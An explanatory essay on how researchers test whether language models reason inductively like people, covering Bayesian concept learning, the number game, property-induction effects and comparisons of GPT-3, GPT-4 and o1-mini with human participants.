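# How to test whether trained models reason inductively the way humans do

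## What inductive reasoning is and what it means to call a model's reasoning human-like

Inductive reasoning means drawing a general or uncertain conclusion from limited observations, which support it without guaranteeing it. Psychologists have long studied it in people, and many researchers now study it in large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a problem from Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, a computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. Someone who cannot see the program learns that it accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64, and has to work out which other numbers it accepts. "Powers of two" and "even numbers" both fit the four examples. *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* also includes a stranger candidate that fits, all powers of two except 4 and 32.

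The four examples fit all of these rules. More examples would exclude some, but there is always another rule that fits every example so far and differs from the obvious one at the next number. Yet the eight people Tenenbaum tested rated the other powers of two close to certain and the remaining numbers close to impossible. So they relied on something that the examples did not contain.

Deduction has no such gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) defines a valid deductive argument as one whose conclusion is true in every logically possible state of affairs that makes the premises true. If the program accepts all powers of two up to 100, then it must accept 32. The premises of an inductive argument give the conclusion only some degree of support. A random sample of 3,200 ravens, all black, strongly supports the conclusion that all ravens are black, but a white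 raven may still turn up. Even sensible inductions sometimes fail. For example, when every pair of points on a circle is joined by a straight line, the maximum number of regions inside the circle is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 for one to five points. The doubling suggests 32 regions for six points, but the maximum is 31.

David Hume argued in 1739 that no argument can justify the step from past cases to the next one. As Henderson reconstructs his reasoning in *The Problem of Induction*, pure logic cannot rule out that the next loaf of bread will fail to nourish, because supposing so involves no contradiction. An appeal to experience cannot settle the matter either, because it already assumes what is in question, that the future will resemble the past. Philosophers still disagree about whether anyone has answered him. Hume's positive proposal matters more for comparing people and machines. He said that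 custom or habit, rather than argument, carries the mind from past cases to the next one. In his terms, asking whether a trained model reasons inductively as people do is partly asking whether it has the same habits.

### Bayes' rule

Probability theory gives those habits a precise form. Let *h* be a hypothesis, here a candidate rule, and *d* the data, here the four numbers. Bayes' rule is

P(*h* | *d*) = P(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*d*)

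The prior, P(*h*), is the probability of the hypothesis before seeing the data. The likelihood, P(*d* | *h*), is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. Their product, divided by P(*d*), gives the posterior, P(*h* | *d*), the probability of the hypothesis after seeing the data. P(*d*) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses being considered, so dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

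To get a likelihood, Tenenbaum assumes that the examples are random draws from the numbers the rule accepts. A rule that accepts *k* numbers then gives each example a probability of 1/*k*, and four examples a probability of (1/*k*)⁴. Among rules that fit the examples, those that accept fewer numbers therefore make the examples more probable, and this advantage grows with every example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can assume that the three rules above are the only candidates, and compare a learner who gives them equal priors with one who gives the strange rule a prior of one in a thousand.

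| Rule | Numbers it accepts | Likelihood of 16, 8, 2, 64 | Posterior, equal priors | Posterior, priors of 49.9%, 50% and 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powers of two (counting 1) | 7 | 1 in 2,401 | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| Even numbers | 50 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 0.008% | 0.04% |
| Powers of two except 4 and 32 | 5 | 1 in 625 | 79.3% | 0.8% |

"Even numbers" ends up with a very low posterior under either set of priors, because four random even numbers would hardly ever all be powers of two. The data are nearly four times as likely under the strange rule as under "powers of two," so only a prior can make "powers of two" the more probable rule. To predict whether the program accepts 32, a learner adds the posteriors of the rules that include it. The total is about 21 percent with equal priors and about 99 percent with the lopsided priors, though both learners saw the same data and applied Bayes' rule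 correctly. A model whose priors differ from people's could therefore reason inductively without error and still disagree with them about nearly everything.

John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap hoped to derive priors from the logical form of sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most now consider this project fatally flawed. If logical form does not determine the priors, they have to come from a learner's history and makeup, and a language model's history is very unlike a person's.

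### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a network of adjustable numerical weights. In the main phase of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually followed more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller, selected set of material. Kempt and Lavie (2026) explain in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that developers usually train the model first on detailed solutions written by people, and then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people rank highly or that a program can check.

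Answers are much easier to check in deduction than in induction. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* that this later training usually concentrates on mathematics and coding, where a right answer exists, whereas the proper answer to an inductive question is often a probability distribution that nobody has written down. To supply such answers, they had a language model turn thousands of everyday scenarios into small probabilistic programs, ran the programs to compute posteriors, and fine-tuned other models on the results.

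A trained model generalizes from examples in two quite different settings. It does so slowly over the whole of training, which changes its weights, and quickly within a single prompt, which doesn't. When prompting, the user supplies a text, which may include examples such as 16, 8, 2 and 64, and the model continues it. A psychology experiment that puts its examples in the prompt tests the quick kind of generalization, which draws on priors the model acquired in training.

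Those priors can affect a model's answers on tasks where a person would have none. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 percent when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. We would not expect a person who can count to 30 to do so much worse at 29.

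A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Users first obtained traces by prompting models to work step by step. Developers now train "reasoning models" to produce them, beginning with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The model generates the trace token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the trace can help the model reach an answer. But training rewards text that people like or work that passes a check, without comparing the text with the computation inside the network. We therefore need evidence to determine whether a trace records how the model reached its answer.

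### Four claims

The phrase "human-like inductive reasoning" can refer to at least four claims. The success claim is that a model solves induction problems as often as people do. The pattern claim is that its judgments vary across problems as people's do, and that it finds the same problems hard and makes the same mistakes on them. The process claim is that it reaches its answers using representations and steps like those people use. The generalization claim is that it will extend what it learned to untested cases as people would.

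Each of these claims can be true without the next. Suppose people find the intended rule in eighty of a hundred number problems. One model also scores eighty, but it misses "multiples of ten", which everyone gets, and solves problems that most people fail, so it matches the human success rate but not the human pattern. Another model stores the average human rating for every number in all hundred problems and looks the ratings up. It reproduces the human pattern perfectly without weighing any rules. If people solve these problems by weighing candidate rules by size and prior probability, and a third model does the same with the same candidates, the process claim is true of that model. But its candidates might cover little besides numbers, so that when it has to learn a new word from three pictures of dalmatians, it generalizes in a way no person would.

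Real cases are less tidy, but they do show that a model can score well without reasoning like people. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 25 models with equal numbers of people in each of four languages on sentences of the form "if … then". People take "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you fifty dollars" to mean that they'll be paid only if they mow it, but they don't take "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" to mean that the pizza exists only if they're hungry. Some models followed the logical truth table for "if" perfectly, more closely than the human participants did, but missed these inferences. The sentences don't test induction from examples.

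The classic example of getting right answers by a different process is Clever Hans, a horse that tapped out answers to arithmetic problems. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, retells his story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on her lecture at a 2025 machine-learning conference. In 1904, an official inquiry in Germany found his abilities genuine because he could perform even without his trainer. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading small, involuntary changes of expression that signaled when to stop tapping. More right answers would not have revealed this. Language models may also reach right answers by a different process. On a set of abstract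 puzzles called ConceptARC, models that produced the right answer stated the intended rule about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for people.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) draws part of the same distinction. It uses "human-level" to mean matching or exceeding human accuracy, which is roughly the success claim, and "human-like" to mean showing similar errors, similar uncertainty and a similar spread of answers across a population, which is the pattern claim. A system that is human-like in this sense can be less accurate than one that isn't.

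### Marr's levels, and what a failure shows

The pattern and process claims belong to different levels of description. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can study any information-processing system at three levels, and Ku and colleagues apply this scheme to language models. The computational level covers the problem the system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr used the example of a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which explains why the order of the items does not change the total. Two registers can agree on every total even if one adds in decimal and the other in binary, and even if one is built from gears and the other from chips.

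Ying and colleagues place comparisons of behavior closest to the computational level, and note that a system might reach human-like judgments through entirely non-human internal representations. The claim that a model reasons by the same process as people belongs to the algorithmic level, where the human process is itself unsettled. Tenenbaum regards his own Bayesian model as a computational-level account, and suggests that the brain may run simpler procedures that approximate it. Anyone who says that a model reasons by the human process is therefore comparing two processes that are not fully known.

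An experiment on probability judgments shows why a match at the level of behavior doesn't establish a match at the level of algorithm. The probability of an event and the probability of its not happening must add up to 1. Ku and colleagues report that GPT-4's answers about logically related events broke this and similar identities, and that the deviations resembled those in human judgments. Its repeated answers to the same question also varied as people's do, most for middling probabilities and least for extreme ones. This is decent evidence of a shared pattern. A shared algorithm would explain it, but so might training on text by people whose judgments already contain the bias.

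Mismatches between models and humans also need careful interpretation. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability that a test is meant to measure, and performance is what the system does when tested. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, but they stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them an object floating without support, so their clumsiness had hidden what they knew. Other failures reflect a real lack of competence. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the grammar.

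Firestone complains that people who compare humans with machines tend to skip this step. They remember that two systems may perform alike for different reasons, but more easily forget that two systems with similar competence may perform differently. A model that misses "powers of two" may lack the rule, or it may have been confused by the wording of the question. The distinction can be misused, since a model's advocate can blame any failure on performance. The examples of the infants and the chimpanzee suggest guarding against this by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again.

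### Whether to call it reasoning

Some of the disagreement about human-likeness is over the word "reasoning" itself. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, thinks it is the wrong word. He observes that the usual definitions describe thinking about something in a logical and systematic way, and that nothing in a language model's training forces it to be logical or systematic. He describes the model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes a context and returns a probability distribution over the next token. On this view, apparent logic is an approximate invariance of that function. If two contexts are logically equivalent, the model should give them nearly the same distribution. If a premise implies a conclusion, the model should give the conclusion a probability near 1. Training rewards these regularities only to the extent that they occur in the data, and models often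 violate them. Højer would replace "reasoning" with "inference", which is already defined in statistics and has no psychological connotations.

This is a serious argument about deduction, but a strict demand for logical invariance would disqualify people too. People judge an argument more valid when they like its conclusion, a bias that Ku and colleagues also report in language models. For induction, Højer concedes most of what is in dispute by describing statistical inference as passing from sample data to a generalization, which is very nearly what induction is. The Markov description doesn't exclude a human-like process either, because it specifies the network's inputs and outputs but not how the network computes one from the other.

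*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) takes the related position that model inference is purely statistical and only resembles reasoning because the training text contains so much human reasoning. On this view, a model continues "smoke" with "fire" because the words occur together, without any grasp of causes. The paper also addresses the objection that models sometimes outperform people. It replies that their training data may have included many similar examples, from which they learned patterns that people find unintuitive. This reply consistently accepts the success claim while denying the process claim. It explains high scores on familiar kinds of puzzle better than it explains the recent AI-assisted breakthroughs in mathematics, which are discussed in Quanta Magazine's interview with Mitchell, *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Mitchell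 also discusses the widely used description of these systems as "alien intelligence", which means that they have cognitive mechanisms different from ours.

Kempt and Lavie agree with much of this about the process, but they argue that the word "reasoning" can still apply to models. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and they hold that it can be purely behavioral. A model that imitates thinking aloud, tests its steps and corrects them is therefore reasoning, even if it understands nothing. They accept that such reasoning is brittle and lacks common sense, but add that most people usually don't reason like Aristotle or Newton either, and get by on habits they could not justify. On their definition, whether a model reasons does not depend on whether the process claim is true.

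They also think the question should be whether machine reasoning is human-level, not whether it is human-like. This is persuasive for problems that have a right answer, and Ying and colleagues agree that copying human errors may be counterproductive in proving theorems or predicting protein structure. But many inductive problems have no right answer that can be specified without mentioning people or choosing a prior. "Powers of two" is the correct response to 16, 8, 2 and 64 only because it is what people conclude, or what the person who set the problem had in mind. A model must therefore already be quite human-like to get a human-level score on such problems.

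Likeness to human reasoning also matters for predicting what a model will do. People predict a partner's actions by simulating the partner's thinking, and Ying and colleagues argue that this is easier with an AI system that reasons the way people do. The benefit depends on the generalization claim, because a user who has seen a model agree with people on familiar cases will expect it to agree on new ones.

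## Tests that extend a property or a number concept from examples

One way to compare a model with people is to show both the same few examples and ask about a case the examples don't settle. Psychologists have two well-studied tasks that do this. In property induction, the examples are kinds of animal or object that share a property, and the question is whether another kind has it too. In the number game, the source of the problem about 16, 8, 2 and 64, the examples are numbers that fit a hidden rule. Both tasks consist of a few words or numbers and a short question, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged.

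### Property induction

*Category-based induction* (Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, 1990) studied arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions, therefore all bears love onions." It defined an argument as strong to the extent that believing the premises makes people believe the conclusion. Experimenters often use a blank property, which is one that people know almost nothing about, such as "has sesamoid bones" or simply "has property P". If the property were "can fly", people would answer from what they know about flying, but with a blank property they can use only what they know about the animals.

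Osherson and colleagues described thirteen regularities in how people judge such arguments. The table illustrates five of them. The arrow points from the animals that have the property to the animals people are asked about.

| Effect | Stronger argument | Weaker argument |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | robins, blue jays → sparrows | robins, blue jays → geese |
| Typicality | robins → all birds | penguins → all birds |
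| Diversity | hippos, hamsters → all mammals | hippos, rhinos → all mammals |
| Monotonicity | sparrows, eagles, hawks → all birds | sparrows, eagles → all birds |
| Non-monotonicity | flies → bees | flies, orangutans → bees |

To show the similarity effect, a reasoner needs only some measure of how alike two animals are. To show the typicality effect, it must also treat robins as closer than penguins to the ordinary bird. A program that knew only which words occur in similar contexts could produce both effects, as long as the contexts of "robin" were more like those of "sparrow" than those of "goose", and more like those of "bird" than the contexts of "penguin" were. Monotonicity requires even less, because a reasoner that counted the premises without reading them would show it.

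The diversity effect is harder to get from word similarity, because comparing each premise with the conclusion is not enough. Hippos and rhinos are so alike that a premise about rhinos adds little to one about hippos. To notice this, a reasoner has to compare the premises with each other, or with the many mammals that resemble neither.

In non-monotonicity, one more animal with the property makes the conclusion less believable. A reasoner that simply averaged similarities could also produce this effect. It would be less confident that bees have a property after learning that flies and orangutans have it than after learning only that flies do, because orangutans are less like bees and lower the average. But averaging would also reduce confidence in some cases where people become more confident. People find it more likely that gorillas have a property when pigs, wolves and foxes have it than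 when only pigs and wolves do, and averaging would reverse this preference if foxes are the least gorilla-like of the three. A reasoner that shows both monotonicity and non-monotonicity, each in the cases where people show it, is therefore much more informative than one that shows only one of them.

Osherson and colleagues explained these effects with the similarity-coverage model, which scores an argument in two parts. The first part is the similarity between the conclusion and the premise most like it. The second part, coverage, takes the smallest category that contains every animal in the argument and measures how well the premises represent its members:

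strength = α × max sim(*p*, *c*) + (1 − α) × average over members *m* of max sim(*p*, *m*)

Here *c* is the conclusion, each maximum is over the premises *p*, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. When the conclusion is a whole category, such as all mammals, only coverage counts.

To see how this yields diversity, suppose there are only four mammals. Hippos and rhinos have a similarity of 0.8, as do hamsters and mice. Every other pair has a similarity of 0.2, and each animal has a similarity of 1 with itself. Hippos and rhinos then cover the four animals at 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, an average of 0.6, while hippos and hamsters cover them at 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.8, an average of 0.9. Adding orangutans weakens the argument about bees for a different reason: it widens the category from insects to all animals. Flies cover the insects fairly well, but flies and orangutans cover the animal kingdom badly.

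The similarity-coverage model produces even the sophisticated effects from similarities and a list of which animals belong to which category. A reasoner limited to word similarity may therefore have most of the information it needs and lack only the procedure for using it.

Another explanation of non-monotonicity is that people may assume a helpful person chose the examples. A helpful person who wanted to show that bees have a property would be unlikely to mention orangutans. Likewise, tigers and lions together can be weaker evidence about all mammals than tigers alone, because someone with all mammals in mind would not have picked two big cats. If this explanation is right, non-monotonicity shows that the reasoner is considering the source of the evidence as well as its content.

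### GPT-3 and GPT-4

Han, Ransom and colleagues (2022), in *Human-like property induction is a challenge for large language models*, tested eleven of the thirteen effects on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced model. For each effect, they generated 100 pairs of arguments from a list of 129 animals. Their prompt stated that, say, dogs have property P and asked whether bears have it. They measured the strength of the argument by the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". GPT-3's judgments matched people's to some degree on six effects. It did best on those that depend on similarity, typicality or how narrow the conclusion is. Its results on monotonicity and non-monotonicity were erratic, and it showed no diversity effect.

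Han and colleagues then asked whether GPT-3 lacked the necessary knowledge of animals or failed to use it. On 36 arguments about horses, its ratings correlated only moderately with people's rankings. The researchers also took embeddings from OpenAI, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a word, and used the similarities between them in the similarity-coverage model. This hybrid correlated 0.92 with people, almost as high as the 0.95 that the similarity-coverage model reached when it used human similarity ratings. On 45 arguments about all mammals, the hybrid correlated 0.49 with people, compared with 0.87 for the version that used human similarity ratings, though GPT-3's own ratings were virtually uncorrelated with people's. If the embeddings reflect the information available to GPT-3, it had much of what human-like answers require but did not use it as people do.

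Han and colleagues also tested five smaller predecessors, from the original GPT to the largest GPT-2, and found that the larger ones did no better. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) had also reported that size had almost no effect on typicality in induction. Han and colleagues therefore predicted that a larger GPT-3 would probably not reason more like people.

GPT-4 came out the next year and did much better, although it differed from GPT-3 in its training as well as its scale. For *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (Han, Ransom and colleagues, 2023), the same team wrote 792 new pairs of arguments about mammals, birds and vehicles, 24 for each effect in each domain. They kept the answers of 110 people, each of whom judged 66 pairs on a six-point scale. GPT-4 judged every pair once. The team tried four prompts and reported GPT-4's results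 with the best one, which told it to write down its reasoning before answering. The table shows in how many of the three domains people and GPT-4 each reliably preferred the argument that the theory predicts. "Specific" conclusions are about one kind of animal or vehicle, and "general" ones are about a whole category.

| Effect | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 3 | 3 |
| Typicality | 3 | 3 |
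| Monotonicity, general | 3 | 3 |
| Monotonicity, specific | 1 | 3 |
| Diversity, general | 0 (reversed in 1) | 2 |
| Diversity, specific | 0 (reversed in 1) | 0 |
| Non-monotonicity, general | 3 | 2 |
| Non-monotonicity, specific | 2 | 0 (reversed in 3) |

GPT-3.5 did poorly, apparently because superficial features such as the order of the two arguments swayed its choices. GPT-4 differed most clearly from people on specific non-monotonicity. In all three domains it preferred the argument with the extra, unrelated premise, and in its written reasoning it often cited the principle that more examples make a conclusion stronger. In 2022, GPT-3 had tended to choose as people do on this effect. The reversal is a good reason not to base a claim on any single effect, since this one alone would oddly suggest that GPT-3 reasoned more like a person than GPT-4 did.

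GPT-4 was not obviously wrong. If orangutans have property P, the property is not limited to insects, but it is also more likely that all animals have it, including bees. Han and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's answers may not account for how someone chose the premises, and they allow that a model might sometimes differ from people by reasoning better. Even if GPT-4 was right, its answers do not match the pattern in people's answers.

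GPT-4 showed the textbook diversity effect for general conclusions about mammals and birds, but the people in the experiment did not show it at all. Han and colleagues suspect that the wide mixture of animals and vehicles obscured the smaller differences within each pair. The effect is fragile in any case, and an earlier study found no sign of it in kindergarteners. A researcher who compared GPT-4 only with the 1990 findings would have counted diversity as a match, even though GPT-4 differed from the people who took the same test.

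In a second experiment, 610 people rated single arguments, 1,168 in all, from 0 to 100. When the conclusion was specific, GPT-4's ratings matched people's nearly as well as the predictions of the similarity-coverage model based on human similarity ratings. But when the premise was about one mammal and the conclusion was about all mammals, GPT-4's ratings were uncorrelated with people's, and GPT-3.5 did better. Han and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback had made GPT-4 less likely to go beyond established facts. They drew no conclusions from differences between models on two-premise arguments with general conclusions, because people disagreed so much about these that even a perfect model could not have fitted the ratings closely.

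Most of these arguments were new, so they are unlikely to have been in GPT-4's training data. The data probably did contain discussions of property induction, perhaps including the 1990 paper that describes the effects. Han and colleagues tested a version from March 2023, and current models may not make the same mistakes.

### Similarity, categories and invented words

Animals in the same category tend to be similar, so it is hard to tell whether a model relies on category or similarity when it extends a property. Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, separated the two by including things that resemble a category's members but don't belong to it. On one of their similarity scales, bees are more similar to birds than penguins are. They asked four open models (2 to 9 billion parameters) questions such as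 whether corgis are "daxable" given that dogs are.

The models said yes to members and no to non-members in 79 to 90 percent of cases, so they were clearly sensitive to categories. They were also more inclined to say yes when the two things were similar. This inclination correlated at 0.59 to 0.68 with a similarity measure fitted to people's judgments of objects, but only at 0.26 to 0.42 with one based on the contexts in which words occur. Similarity of context, at least as measured here, therefore explains these models' behavior poorly. People are also influenced by both category membership and similarity. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Steven Sloman, they extended properties from birds to robins more readily than from birds to penguins, even though they agreed that penguins are birds.

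When a test uses real animals, no one can be sure what the training text already said about them. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing both the entities and their properties. They arranged eight made-up entities in a tree, gave those on the same branch shared properties, and mixed sentences about them into the continued training of two families of open models, at roughly 2 to 4 percent of the tokens. One more property appeared with only one entity. After training, the models assigned this property to that entity's closest relative, which had never appeared with it, with a higher probability than they assigned comparable properties to more distant entities. When Sobotka and colleagues removed the shared properties from the text, the difference disappeared.

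Training a model to predict the next token is enough to produce a similarity effect, provided the text describes related things in overlapping ways. The models never had to sort anything into categories during training. The effect is therefore weak evidence that a model shares any special human mechanism, but it doesn't show that people use a different process. One influential theory holds that children's categories also emerge gradually from overlapping properties.

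In the same experiment, larger models showed the effect more weakly when the amount of text was held constant. Sobotka and colleagues think this is because larger models memorize each fact so quickly that they have less need to organize the facts by category, and the larger models did memorize faster. In a separate test, repeating a conflicting grouping a few times in the prompt was enough to override the one the models had learned in training. Putting many examples in a prompt may therefore change the categories the test is supposed to measure.

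### The number game and the size principle

In the number game, the candidate rules are easy to list, so we can use Tenenbaum's size principle to calculate how much each further example should matter. If a rule accepts all *n* examples, their likelihood is (1/size)ⁿ, where size is how many numbers the rule accepts.

There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and six powers of two from 2 to 64. (The earlier table also counted 1, which makes seven.) If the only example is 16, its likelihood is 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", a ratio of 8.3 to 1 in favor of the powers. Each further example that is a power of two multiplies the ratio by 8.3, so four examples favor the powers by about 4,800 to 1. A learner might, however, begin by thinking "even numbers" ten times as probable as "powers of two", because it is the more familiar rule.

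| Examples | Likelihood ratio for powers of two | Odds after including the prior | Probability of "powers of two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 for even numbers | 45% |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 | 6.9 to 1 for powers of two | 87% |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 | 58 to 1 for powers of two | 98% |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | about 4,800 to 1 | about 480 to 1 for powers of two | 99.8% |

The prior determines which rule the learner favors after one example but has little effect after four. A learner who checked only whether each rule fits the examples would stay at ten to one for even numbers however many powers of two turned up, because both rules would fit them all. The size principle therefore predicts that as examples of a narrow rule accumulate, the learner should become less willing to accept numbers outside it. This is a behavioral signature, a pattern that some theories predict and others do not.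 The formula also gives the same answer for any order of examples, so it cannot explain an effect of order on people's judgments.

People's ratings roughly follow the predicted course. According to *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), people who have seen only 16 rate 64 about 50 percent likely to belong. Both of the rules above include 64, so anyone who considered only those two would be certain that it belongs. People must also have considered concepts that include 16 but exclude 64, such as "numbers near 16". After all four examples, they still give other even numbers, such as 24, some chance of belonging, while the two-rule calculation gives 24 a chance of only 0.2 percent. Perhaps people's initial preference for even numbers is much stronger than ten to one, or perhaps they give each new example less weight than the formula does.

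*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (2025) looks for the same pattern in language models. If the rule were "even numbers", it would be a surprising coincidence for the examples 2, 16 and 4 to all be powers of two. The models' sensitivity to this coincidence depended on how the researchers prompted them. With the more effective prompting method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, agreed almost perfectly with people in the number game.

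### People and o1-mini on the same number sets

Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, reached a less favorable conclusion. They used an existing collection of human answers to 255 sets of one to four numbers. For each set, at least nine people had answered yes or no for other numbers between 1 and 100. Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same sets to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, and averaged its answers over ten runs.

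They compared people and o1-mini with a Bayesian model that adds up posteriors as described earlier. Its hypotheses include rules, such as even numbers or primes, and intervals, such as 20 to 30. The intervals represent judgments by similarity because they group nearby numbers. They measured mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0, when two patterns of response are identical, to 1. The divergence averaged 0.36 between people and the Bayesian model and 0.56 between o1-mini and the model.

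Most of the difference between people and o1-mini came from sets with a single example. When the only example was the number 10 or the number 15, people accepted some nearby numbers and some that fit a rule, such as multiples of five, while o1-mini accepted the example itself and little else. With three examples, rules were prominent in the answers of both people and o1-mini. With four, o1-mini was about as close to the Bayesian model as people were.

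To explain this, Bazigaran and Sohn altered the Bayesian model one part at a time. The version that fitted o1-mini best, with a divergence of 0.42, ignores priors and adopts the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. The intervals can be as narrow as a single number, so after 16 alone the hypothesis "only 16" has a likelihood of 1, the maximum. This version takes the size principle to an extreme and does not generalize until a second example rules out that hypothesis. It fitted people worst, with a divergence of 0.66. Removing the size principle barely changed the fit to people, leaving a divergence of 0.33, so these data provide little evidence that people rely on it.

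Bazigaran and Sohn also conclude that o1-mini relies more on mathematical rules, while people combine rules with similarity. The evidence for this is weaker, because the fitted prior weight on rules rather than intervals was 1 for o1-mini and 0.9 for people, so by this measure people also rely heavily on rules. The fitted model still described o1-mini poorly, with a divergence of 0.49. A weight of 1 also rules out every interval, including the one-number intervals that the maximum-likelihood account needs. o1-mini's lack of similarity judgments is easier to see in its answers. After 10 and 3, people's acceptance fell gradually with distance from the examples, and o1-mini's did not.

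Some of the contrast between o1-mini and people may come from the form of the question. Someone who must answer yes or no, and always gives the more probable answer, will say no to every number they consider less than 50 percent likely. After a single example, that could be nearly every number. O1-mini might therefore have had graded expectations much like people's that its answers didn't show. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* avoids forced answers by measuring the probability that GPT-4 gives to "yes". The human curves are also hard to interpret because they are averages over individuals. If one person who sees 16 thinks of even numbers and another thinks of numbers near 16, the group appears to weigh two hypotheses even though each person considered only one.

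The other models Bazigaran and Sohn tested did worse than o1-mini. DeepSeek-V3 largely failed to go beyond the examples, and the small Llama 3 sometimes accepted nearly every number. Bazigaran and Sohn also list GPT-4o among the weak performers, which seems to conflict with its near-perfect agreement with people in the study of suspicious coincidences. In their appendix, however, they call the model GPT-4o-mini, so the two studies may have used different models. If they used the same one, the prompt caused most of the difference between the results, and neither result describes how GPT-4o does induction in general.

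### Which claims the tasks can support

These tasks bear most directly on the pattern claim, because they show which conclusions people and models prefer and by how much. They are of little use for measuring success, because nobody can look up whether bees have property P, and the single example 16 doesn't determine whether 64 fits the concept.

These tasks can rule out simple accounts of the process a model uses, but several accounts usually remain. A reasoner that only counts premises cannot produce non-monotonicity, and one that only checks whether a rule fits cannot become more confident in "powers of two" as examples accumulate. The similarity-coverage model and reasoning about a helpful informant both predict that adding orangutans to the premises will weaken the argument about bees, and people's answers have not settled which is right.

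Supporting the generalization claim requires a wider range of properties than these experiments used. With real properties, people compare categories differently depending on the property. They extend an anatomical property to sharks more readily from goldfish than from wolves, but this preference disappears for a behavioral property. They also consider causal links, so they judge that monkeys are more likely to share a property with bananas, which they eat, than with mice. When Han and colleagues gave GPT-4 a handful of such problems, it picked up on the causal links but seemed likely to miss many of the effects that depend on the property. A model could therefore match people on every blank property but differ from them when the question is about a disease or a diet.

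## Tests that ask for a hidden rule or a choice of evidence

Players in the number game get no feedback on their guesses. Other induction tasks give feedback after every answer, so researchers can follow how guesses change as evidence comes in, and some let the learner choose what to test next. Both features help test the process claim, because two learners may reach the same rule after making different mistakes or looking for different evidence.

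### Learning what "wudsy" means

Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman published a large study of this kind in 2016. Participants saw a set of one to five objects that differed in size, color and shape, and picked out the ones they thought were "wudsy", a made-up word. They then saw the correct answer before the next set. A full list had 25 sets, with about 75 objects in total, and about 22 people worked on each list.

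The study covered 112 rules. Thirty-four are propositional, meaning they can be written with only "and", "or" and "not". Examples are "blue" and "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 require first-order logic, which adds "every" and "there is". These rules can also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only medium-sized object" or "the same color as a triangle".

Suppose "wudsy" means "blue or small", and the first few wudsy objects all happen to be blue. Most people will conclude that it means "blue". When a small green circle appears, they will say it isn't wudsy, and the group's accuracy will drop on that object. Human accuracy over the 75 objects therefore dips where an object contradicts a popular hypothesis. If a model's accuracy dips at the same objects, that is some evidence that it was using similar hypotheses.

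For a long time, the probabilistic language of thought was the account that best fitted these learning curves. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that people think in a mental language, in which simple concepts combine into complex ones much as words combine into sentences. The probabilistic version is a computer program that researchers give a list of basic concepts, such as "blue", "circle", "and" and "not", and a grammar for combining them. It generates candidate rules, gives shorter rules a higher prior, and applies Bayes' rule to the labels seen so far. To allow for lapses, it sometimes guesses instead of using its rules, at rates that the researchers fit to human answers. Piantadosi and his colleagues ran the program with different lists of basic concepts to find which best reproduced the human curves.

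### Four experiments with language models

A language model has no such list of concepts and no built-in procedure for weighing rules. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested whether one could match people anyway. The prompt described the objects in words, such as "medium blue rectangle", and included the correct labels for all earlier sets.

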